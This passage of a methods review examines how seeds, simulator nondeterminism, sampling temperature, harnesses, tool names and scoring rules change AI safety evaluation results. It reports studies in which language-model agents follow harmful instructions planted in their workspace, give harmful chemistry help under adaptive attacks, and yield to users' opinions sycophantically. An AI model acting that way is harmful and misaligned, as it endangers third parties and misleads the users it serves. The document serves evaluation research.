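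Tetteh and Fleming trained ten PPO-Lagrangian agents on MetaDrive's hard level and tested each for 50 episodes, counting an episode as catastrophic if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit. Overall, 31.6% of episodes were catastrophic, but the rate for individual agents ranged from 14% to 60%. The standard error of the overall rate is 4.1 percentage points when calculated from the ten agents' rates, but would be 2.1 points if the 500 episodes were treated as independent. The 500 episodes therefore provide about as much information about the method as 130 independent ones.

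Tetteh and Fleming's own method adds a reward bonus based on how a vision-language model rates images of the scene. It reduced the catastrophe rate by 12.2 points, to 19.4%. They based their 95% interval for the reduction on seeds, which gave a range of 3.2 to 21.8 points. Treating every episode as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 7 to 18 points and made the result look much more certain.

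They also replicated the experiment by accident. They trained a second set of agents to test a change to the method, but the software did not apply the change in MetaDrive, so both sets ran with the same settings. On the hard level, the catastrophe rate was 19.4% for the ten agents in the first set and 27.6% for the five in the second. On the four seeds that appeared in both sets, the rate rose from 23% to 34.5%. PPO-Lagrangian's rate was 30.5%, so the new method looked safer than PPO-Lagrangian the first time and less safe the second. Four agents are too few to establish which method is safer, but the results show that reusing the same seeds does not guarantee the same outcome.

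### When no violations occur

Rare violations make all of this harder, because a small test will often contain none. If each run has an independent chance $p$ of a violation, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

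| Runs without a violation | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a violation in one run out of four. Too few runs can also hide a difference between agents. Suppose one agent violates a rule in 1 of 1,000 runs and another in 1 of 200. If a tester runs each agent 100 times, there is a 55% chance that neither commits a violation and the two look equally safe, even though the second violates the rule five times as often.

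The bound applies only to what the tester sampled independently. One agent in Tetteh and Fleming's second set had no catastrophic episodes in 50, which gives an exact upper bound of 5.8% for that agent on the scenarios tested. Another agent in the set, trained by the same method with a different seed, had a catastrophic episode rate of 48%. Testing the first agent for longer would have lowered its bound but provided no information about the second agent.

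For a claim about the method, $n$ has to be the number of independently trained agents. If ten agents each complete 1,000 episodes without a violation, the upper bound on each agent's violation rate is 0.3%. But up to 26% of future training runs could still produce an agent that fails the same test.

### Driving simulators that change the verdict

Rerunning the same driving system in the same scenario can change the test result in some driving simulators. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated tests in five setups built on two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. In one scene, the car stopped short of a bicycle on the first run and hit it on the second. In another, the car drove normally on one run but left the road and crashed into a building on a later one.

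Depending on the setup and the safety requirement, 1% to 74% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others. Running each test several times and keeping the worst result uncovered 12 to 888 more failures than running it once.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each. In 96 of them, the number of safety violations changed between runs, and 46 of those scenarios had three or more outcomes. Collisions with other vehicles were among the violations that varied most. In one scenario, another car cut in front of the test car on some runs and caused a severe crash. On other runs it stayed further back, and the test car recovered from a milder collision.

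They traced most of the differences to the start of the simulation. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the sensor data differed within the first three observations. They suspect that parallel tasks finish in varying orders and that rounding errors grow as vehicles interact. CARLA also has a known fault in its collision detection, which would affect the safety metric directly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also names image processing and communication delays between software components as causes for a robot in Gazebo.

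MetaDrive was far more stable in the tests by Osikowicz and colleagues, where outcomes varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. Tetteh and Fleming had trouble with the same simulator, but they used random traffic and reused one simulator instance from episode to episode, which may explain the difference. A simulator's repeatability depends partly on its settings, so a report should include them.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were unstable and removed them from its dataset. That makes sense for training a program to predict test results, but in a safety evaluation it could remove important evidence, because verdicts flip most easily in near misses, when the car barely avoids a crash.

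### Language-model agents at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a language model always chooses the most probable next token, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested this with three models, two harnesses and two temperatures per model. The study measured task success rather than safety, running each of the twelve configurations ten times on 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all.

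The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at temperature 0. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in one harness at that setting. How the server rounds numbers, groups requests and divides the calculation between processors can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher.

In an agent, one different token can change the rest of the run. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

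Temperature can also change the average score. In the smaller harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Its best run at 0 scored 21.4%, well below its worst run at 1.0, which scored 28.8%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Another model, Devstral-2, scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. Setting the temperature to 0 to make a test repeatable can therefore lower one model's score by about a third and leave another's almost unchanged, and the results still won't be fully repeatable.

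Repeated attempts matter for safety because an attacker can often try again. In the larger harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If these tasks had been attacks, the single-attempt success rate would have understated the risk from an attacker with five tries.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave models harmful requests under different seeds and temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Decisions were less stable on requests that the models complied with more often, so a single response is least reliable on borderline requests, where a safety test is most informative.

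## Experiments on the test conditions of language-model agents

Scores from repeated runs of one language-model agent usually differ by a few points. Researchers have found much larger differences after changing the harness, the answer format or the scoring rule, and most of these tests measure safety directly. Their weakness is that a harness combines prompts, tools, permissions and limits, so changing it changes many settings at once.

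### The same questions in four set-ups

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras put 2,617 questions to six leading models from early 2026, once in each of four set-ups. The questions came from four sources:

- BBQ tests for social stereotypes with questions about short passages. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct choice is "unknown".
- TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, so it tests knowledge as well as honesty.
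- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, supply 125 harmful requests and 375 harmless ones that can look harmful. A model should refuse the harmful requests and answer the rest.
- In the sycophancy questions, a user expresses strong views and asks for the model's opinion. An answer that gives in to the user's views counts as unsafe.

The baseline was direct prompting, a single call to the model with no tools. The other three set-ups were simple harnesses:

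- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt itself.
- In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into parts, has separate calls to the model (the workers) answer them, and combines the results in a final call.

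After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The exclusions included 2,000 sycophancy answers that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini has no sycophancy results.

| Set-up | Safe answers | Change from direct (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
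| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Map-reduce therefore produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two harnesses had an average effect close to zero, but the ReAct result is weak evidence about real agents because the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs. Without a tool call, the ReAct harness never calls the model a second time.

The multi-agent average combines larger effects that partly cancel out. The critic raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer.

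The effect of map-reduce also varied by benchmark. Scores fell by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and by about 8 on BBQ, barely changed on sycophancy, and rose by 8.4 on XSTest and OR-Bench. The rise may not reflect safer behavior. Three quarters of the XSTest and OR-Bench requests are harmless, so a harness that makes models refuse less often tends to raise the score. Moving from direct prompting to map-reduce cut GPT-5.2's wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

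Among the five models with results on all four benchmarks, Llama 4 had the lowest overall score under direct prompting and the second highest under map-reduce. Its score rose by only 0.9 points from direct prompting to map-reduce, while the other four models' scores fell by between 6 and 16 points.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. Under map-reduce, such a question goes through four steps:

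1. The first call receives the whole question with its lettered options and writes several sub-questions.
2. Each worker receives one sub-question. The sub-questions rarely repeat the options, so the worker doesn't know what the possible answers are.
3. The workers answer in free text.
4. The final call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and has to choose a letter.

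Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to check this. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 first-call prompts, but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts.

A further experiment put the options back into every worker's prompt, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers under direct prompting, 157 under map-reduce and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-5.2 recovered between 40% and 66%. Llama 4 gave 158 safe answers under direct prompting and 143 under map-reduce both with and without the options, so it recovered none of the loss. The missing options therefore explain much of the drop for most models, but not all of it. The restored prompts also told workers to consider the options, and that instruction may account for part of the recovery.

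Longer reasoning doesn't explain the drop under map-reduce. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step about intact questions, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered their scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points.

The wording of a harness's internal prompts can change results even if its structure stays the same. Gringras built several chains of four calls that differed only in how strongly they told the model to check its answer. A mild instruction moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. A strong instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. On questions whose passage gave the answer, the models answered "unknown" 9.4% of the time on average with a single direct call and 31.6% with the strong instruction. A paper that names its harness but doesn't print these prompts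 leaves out a setting that can change a bias score by 20 points.

Even harnesses with the same design name can affect scores differently. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce harness but only 4 with a map-reduce chain from LangChain, a popular library for building agents. In the LangChain version, the workers also see the original question.

### Multiple choice and free text

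Gringras then tested answer format on its own, giving five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and free-text versions. Free text raised the safety scores by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 9.2 points.

The two formats were scored differently, which may explain part of these gaps of about 5 to 20 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice letter and compared it with the answer key, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the free text. If the judge was lenient, the models' behaviour may have changed less than the scores. Gringras found no lenient verdicts when another language model checked 30 of the BBQ answers, but no person regraded them. The samples were also small, with 30 questions from TruthfulQA and 70 on sycophancy.

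Map-reduce lowered the scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but free text raised them, so the format gap doesn't by itself explain the fall under map-reduce. A more likely cause is the mismatch between steps. The workers answer without seeing the options, and the final call has to turn their answers into one of those options. The format experiment can't confirm this, because every call in it received the full question.

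### Two models moving in opposite directions

The sycophancy results are the clearest example of how little an average can tell us about one model. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion. The first two columns of results cover 500 multiple-choice questions, and the last two cover the 70 questions in the separate format test.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Multiple choice | Free text |
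|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

Under map-reduce, Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. The average across all five models rose by 0.4 points, so a tester who looked only at the average would conclude that the harness had no effect.

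The table also contains two ranking reversals. Opus looks safer than GPT-5.2 under direct prompting but less safe under map-reduce. In the format test, GPT-5.2 leads in multiple choice, but Opus leads in free text.

Gringras suggests that the sub-questions may explain the opposite movements. Some repeat the user's political leaning, values or opinions, passing them to workers that would otherwise not see them. Opus repeated such details in about half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 in about a quarter. When Opus repeated them, it resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of cases, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. However, DeepSeek repeated them most often and lost only 4.2 points. Questions that prompt a model to repeat these details may also be the ones on which it would have agreed with the user anyway.

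### The effect of the scoring rule

An earlier version of Gringras's study detected refusals with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. Gringras later replaced it with a judge model, as the original plan had specified, and compared five exploratory findings under both scorers. Only one stayed much the same. The keyword program had created, reversed or exaggerated the other four. For example, the measured change in DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests was −14.2 points with the keyword program and +3.6 with the judge.

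Safety scores also depend on how the scorer treats unreadable answers. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini's score under ReAct fell by 1.6 points if an answer without a recognisable letter counted as unsafe, and rose by 0.6 if such answers were left out. Leaving them out also reduced Opus's loss under map-reduce from 14.7 points to 10.7. A user may reasonably regard an unreadable answer as a failure, but it isn't evidence of bias or sycophancy.

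Gringras lists several limits to these findings. The benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, so the results may not carry over to tests of dangerous capabilities or deliberate deception. The harnesses are basic, without web search or memory. Opus helped to build the test software, which could have subtly favoured it. Without Opus, the average fall under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3. Each model answered each question only once per set-up, so changes of a point or two for a single model could be due to chance.

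### Complete agents in several harnesses

Other researchers have tested models in harnesses that people use for real work, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw. They give the agent an ordinary task in a workspace that also contains harmful instructions, and record whether the agent follows them.

In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) ran every combination of four harnesses and five models once on each of 328 cases. Of the 6,560 runs, 68.0% were unsafe, and nearly all of the unsafe runs still completed the user's task, so a test of task performance would have missed the problem.

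When Zhou and colleagues excluded inconclusive runs and safe runs in which the agent may never have encountered the harmful content, the share of unsafe runs ranged from 58.0% to 93.7%. No harness was safest with all five models. OpenClaw had the lowest share with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Plus, and another open-source harness, Hermes, had the lowest with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

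Qwen did keep the same rank, with the lowest rate in every harness, from 58.0% in OpenClaw to 63.9% in Codex. If the runs are independent, each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the six-point difference between these two harnesses could be due to chance. We can't use the published intervals to check this, because they reflect the choice of tasks and not the variation between reruns.

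Repeated runs make the evidence stronger in the study by Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*. They tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 128 cases, with three runs per case. Four of the models ran in all three harnesses. The table shows their attack success rates, with the standard deviation over the three repeats:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% ± 3.7 | 37.3% ± 2.1 | 65.4% ± 3.6 |
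| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% ± 3.2 | 12.6% ± 1.6 | 23.8% ± 2.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% ± 4.5 | 55.2% ± 3.9 | 65.6% ± 4.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% ± 3.7 | 26.8% ± 4.2 | 14.8% ± 1.7 |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as likely to carry out the harmful action in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It was the safest model in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. The differences between these two models are several times the variation between repeats, so they are unlikely to be due to sampling luck. GLM-5.2 also completed 92.9% of the ordinary tasks in Nanobot, so its low attack rate there didn't come from failing to do anything.

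The harness itself may not explain all of the difference in attack rates, however. According to the paper's appendix, the OpenClaw runs used that harness's lowest thinking setting. All other inference controls stayed at the providers' defaults. The models may therefore have reasoned less in OpenClaw than in the other two harnesses, and OpenClaw had the highest attack rate for three of the four models. Bai and colleagues disclose the thinking setting, so it isn't hidden, but it confounds any comparison of the harnesses.

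A reader can't recover the provider defaults from the paper. If the harness sends no temperature, for instance, the provider's default applies, and the paper doesn't give the value. The released run records include the inference configuration, but they may not contain a value that the harness never sent. Bai and colleagues warn that providers' serving policies can also change later. The omission could matter, given how much temperature changed one model's score in the software-repair tests, but the default's effect on safety will be unknown until someone repeats the benchmark at other temperatures.

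Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied harmful content that stays in an agent's memory, tools or files and affects a later task in *HarnessSafe*. They tested seven harnesses on 328 cases, with one run per case. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the harmful chain of events stops earlier. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code, with an attack success rate of 16.9%, and 62.3 in Codex, with a rate of 4.0%.

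Kimi K3 is a counterexample. It scored 43.3 in its developer's own harness, Kimi Code, and 44.5 in Hermes, a difference of about one point. Neither harness could run all the cases, so the comparison is approximate.

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking here too. Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol looks safer than Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 0-to-100 score (62.3 against 58.7), but less safe on attack success rate (4.0% against 1.3%). Those rates correspond to only about 13 and 4 successful attacks, so a rerun could change the comparison of attack success rates.

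These three studies also use the phrase "attack success rate" for different events. Zhou and colleagues count a forbidden attempt as unsafe even if it fails. Bai and colleagues require the harmful outcome to occur, and Zhang and colleagues require confirmed evidence of a violation. Bai and colleagues also used a March 2026 release of OpenClaw, while Zhang and colleagues used one from July. These differences make it misleading to rank the studies' percentages against one another.

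Permissions are another shared setting that may raise the rates. Zhang and colleagues used the most permissive mode that each harness supported without a person present. Zhou and colleagues had software answer permission requests. In everyday use, a person might refuse some of those requests.

### Science agents and their base models

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) compared how four GPT models responded to 50 harmful chemistry requests when run alone and inside five scientific harnesses. In the ordinary tests, they sampled three answers to each request and counted the request as successful if at least one answer was harmful.

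When requests were plainly worded, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of them, both on its own and in the STELLA harness. The rate was 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. A newer model, GPT-6-Luna, gave harmful help on 2% to 4% of the same requests in every harness, about the same as on its own.

GPT-6-Luna's low rates did not hold in a stronger test that adapted to the model's replies. Without a harness, the model gave harmful help on 2% of requests, compared with 8% to 30% inside the harnesses. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. GPT-5.2's rate was already 56% without a harness, and one harness, CACTUS, lowered it to 36%. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive test only once because of its cost, so they could not measure how much the rates vary between runs.

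They also switched off the tools or memory in two harnesses and repeated the adaptive test. The rates changed by at most 6 points and in no consistent direction, so the cause may be the instructions, the repeated calls or a combination of parts.

Counting a request as a success if any of three tries gives a harmful answer produces higher rates than averaging over single tries. DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 averaged 50% per try, but 72% of requests succeeded at least once in three tries. The counting rule can also reverse a comparison. On one set of reworded requests, GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 22.7% per try in the STELLA harness and 26.7% alone, so it looked slightly safer in the harness. When one harmful answer in three tries was enough, the rates were 40% in the harness and 36% alone, so it looked less safe there.

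A low rate of harmful answers may also reflect poor performance. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the plain requests on its own but only 8.7% in DrugAgent, yet the average rate of harmful answers stayed below 3% in both cases. Many of its answers were therefore neither refusals nor useful enough for the judges to count as harmful. A more capable model in the same harness could be more dangerous. All three judges were copies of GPT-5.5, also one of the models tested. Lee and colleagues call for experts to check whether the chemistry is correct.

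### Changing only the names of tools

Researchers can isolate the effect of tool names more cleanly than the effect of a whole harness. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) changed the names or descriptions of tools in three security benchmarks but kept the tasks, harmful actions and scoring rules the same. They ran agents 28,904 times.

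Replacing tool names that hinted at danger with neutral ones raised the attack success rate in one benchmark by 11.7 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a second benchmark, replacing neutral names with more alarming ones lowered the rate by 11.0 and 4.1 points, respectively. In the third, renaming a tool barely changed the attack success rate, but the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks that needed the tool fell by 5.4 points.

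Alarming names seem to lower the attack rate only partly by making models more cautious. In a control experiment on the second benchmark, Karamchandani and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with new neutral names that matched the alarming ones in length and form. The neutral names lowered the attack rate by 8.5 points, compared with 11.0 for the alarming names. A benchmark designer could therefore shift a safety score with a name that seems unrelated to safety.

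### Where the parallel with frame skip and episode length holds

Frame skip and map-reduce both change the information an agent has when it makes a decision. A robot that repeats each action four times doesn't respond to what happens in between, and a map-reduce worker doesn't receive the answer options. The software can make either change without the experimenter noticing. The same robot name in two libraries, or the same name for a harness design, can also refer to different settings.

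The limit on how much a model may write is an even closer counterpart to episode length. Gringras planned to allow harnessed models 2,048 tokens per answer but set 1,024 by mistake, and disclosed the error. The analysis excluded 625 empty answers, of which 519 had reached an output cap. On multiple-choice questions, 3.0% of Gemini's answers were unreadable through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, compared with 0.6% through Google's Vertex AI. The 1,024-token limit applied to Gemini's calls through OpenRouter. When an answer is cut off, the score depends on how the tester counts it, as with a robot whose episode ends early.

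If every try at every request had independently had DrugAgent's average 50% chance of producing a harmful answer, three tries would have produced at least one for 87.5% of requests. The observed figure was 72%, because some requests produced harmful answers repeatedly and others never did. The share of robot episodes with a violation is likewise lower when violations cluster in a few episodes.

Unlike the robot results, a language-model agent's result can't be corrected for a different harness without running the test again. Frame skip is a number, and a researcher with a complete record of a robot's run can recount its costs exactly under another rule. Harnesses don't fall on a numerical scale, and the transcript of a run in Claude Code doesn't show what the model would have done in Codex. No formula would have predicted that the same harness would lower Opus's score by 16.8 points and raise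 Llama 4's by 18.8.

A reinforcement learning agent can learn during training to compensate for its frame skip, whereas testers normally receive a language model already trained. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that developers train models with particular harnesses, which could give a model an advantage in one harness that it lacks in another.

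Finally, a harness can be part of the product. A researcher comparing two models should treat the harness as an environment setting and keep it the same for both. But if a company wants to know whether its coding agent is safe, the harness is part of the agent, and a result from a different harness may not apply. In one preliminary comparison that Gertler and colleagues describe, OpenAI found that a harmful tendency could fall more than 100-fold under its production harness and system prompt, compared with its research set-up. The result applies only to that one evaluation, but a gap that large means a score from a research harness could greatly overstate or understate the risk of the product people use.

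## Whether the harness or the model matters more

Researchers have reached very different estimates of how much of the gap between two agents' scores comes from the models and how much from the harnesses. In one experiment, harnesses produced almost eight times as much variance as models. In another, the range across models was 5.2 times the range across harnesses. Nearly all of this work measures task success, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

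### Splitting the variance into four parts

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. Suppose a tester runs every model in every harness several times. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, break each score down as follows, where $m$ is the model, $h$ the harness and $r$ the run:

$$y_{mhr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mhr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the difference between the model's average and $\mu$, and $\beta_h$ is the difference between the harness's average and $\mu$. The interaction, $\gamma_{mh}$, is what remains of a model-harness pair's average after subtracting those three terms. It is large when a harness suits some models better than others. The last term is the difference between the run's result and its pair's average. If every pair has the same number of runs, the squares of the last four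 terms, summed over all runs, add up to the total squared difference from $\mu$, so their shares of that total sum to 100%.

In this made-up example, two models each run twice in two harnesses, and the scores are attack success rates:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8%, 12% | 28%, 32% | 20% |
| Model B | 28%, 32% | 8%, 12% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

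Both models average 20% and so do both harnesses, so the model and harness shares are zero. Each model-harness pair's average is 10 points from 20%, and each run is 2 points from its pair's average. Over eight runs, the interaction contributes 8 × 10² = 800 and the repeated runs contribute 8 × 2² = 32, which gives shares of 96% and 4%. Both choices matter even though the averages are equal, because each model's attack rate triples in its worse harness and the safer model in one harness is the more dangerous one in the other.

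### The case for the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often accounts for at least as much variance as the model. (They are a different group from the one behind *HarnessSafe*.) They reason that the harness controls what enters the model's context and what carries over from step to step. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines how soon evidence of a mistake reaches the model and whether the model can undo it. These differences have more time to build up on long tasks.

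They cite results from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. On a smaller set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when testers replaced a specialised harness with a general one. Adding a single search tool to one harness reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The authors acknowledge, though, that different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so the leaderboards can't show which part of a harness caused the differences in scores.

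They therefore ran their own controlled grid, with three models in three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks, twice per pair. The minimal harness kept every past step in the model's context and neither retried failed tool calls nor checked results. The improved harness summarised old steps, retrieved relevant ones and retried failures. The full harness added self-checks and could return the agent to an earlier state. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

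| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance across harnesses, averaged over the models, was 7.80 times the variance across models, averaged over the harnesses. In a breakdown calculated from the individual runs, the harness accounts for 87% of the variation, the model for 3%, the interaction between them for 9%, and repeated runs for 1%.

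The design favours this result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard (44.6 to 45.4), which keeps the variance across models small. The minimal harness makes the variance across harnesses large, and without it the ratio falls from 7.80 to about 3.3. The researchers don't present 7.80 as universal, and they concede that they can't test whether models are "comparable" independently of the harness, since leaderboard scores depend on harnesses too.

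In the grid, the order of two models changed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those changes are weak evidence of a ranking reversal because they depend on a gap of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs. The grid may also understate the noise between runs. The two runs of a pair never differed by more than a point, while Bjarnason and colleagues saw spreads of 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten runs on software-repair tasks, even though they used five times as many tasks.

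### The case for the model

The strongest evidence that the model matters more comes from Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times per configuration. Each model ran in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its developer's own harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they estimated an average effect for every model and harness on a scale from 0 to 1. The model effects spanned a range of 0.451, which is 5.2 times the range of 0.087 for the harness effects.

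This ratio compares ranges, whereas the 7.80 compares variances, which are in squared units. The corresponding ratio of standard deviations is 2.8. The Harbor models also ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so large differences between them are unsurprising. Each developer's harness ran only that developer's models, so it is hard to tell how much a harness's results reflect its general quality and how much they reflect its fit with one model family.

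The paper's separate benchmark, Harbor-Index, has 82 difficult tasks, and nine models attempted each one once per harness. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 therefore leads if both models use their own harness or both use Terminus-2. But if GPT-5.5 runs in Terminus-2 and Opus in Claude Code, Opus leads by one task.

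Wang and colleagues separated the parts more cleanly. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three seeds, and served every model from the same local set-up. The shares varied by type of task:

| Type of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Memory | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
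| Data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The model accounted for the largest share on average, but the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter. No harness was best for every model. Most leads were also uncertain. The 95% interval for the best harness's lead excluded zero in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type.

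The current version of Yao, Tan and colleagues' *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models, seven harnesses and 274 general tasks. In its published averages, the model accounts for 51% of the variance and the harness for 11%. The remaining 38% combines the interaction between them with run-to-run noise, because each configuration attempted each task only once. Qwen3.8 has a large influence on these figures. Its average scores in the seven harnesses had a standard deviation of 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 to 3.0 for the other nine models, and it accounts for 83% of the variance across harnesses within models.

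### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. Adding a very weak model to a comparison usually raises the model share, even though no harness has changed. Leaving out the two weakest models in *Harness-Bench* lowers the model share from 51% to 31% and raises the harness share from 11% to 28%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar change in their memory tasks. The variance across harnesses was 0.64 times the variance across models when they included all five models, and 1.45 times when they included only the three in their main results table, with the same tasks, harnesses and runs.

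The choice of harnesses also affects how much of the variation in results is attributed to the harness. Comparing a bare loop with a harness that checks its own work will produce a larger share than comparing several mature products. Both comparisons are valid, but a developer deciding whether to build error recovery needs the first, while a customer choosing between finished products needs the second.

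Task length probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. The Harbor suite includes question sets such as SimpleQA and GPQA, which give a harness less to do than a long repair task. In *MedicalHarness*, the harness share was highest on memory tasks, where the patient's history is too long for the model to read at once. But the share was under 10% on browser tasks, which usually took several times as many tokens. What the harness has to manage seems to matter more than length alone.

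Studies also differ in which sources of variance they include in the total. Benchmark difficulty accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the Harbor scores, and Shi and colleagues removed it before comparing the effects of models and harnesses. Had they kept it, a factor that explained 10% of the variance within benchmarks would have explained only 2.5% of the total. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) includes difficulty. Differences between tasks account for about 33% of its total variance, differences between benchmarks for 26%, and unexplained variation for 24%. All effects involving a model or a harness together account for the remaining 18% or so.

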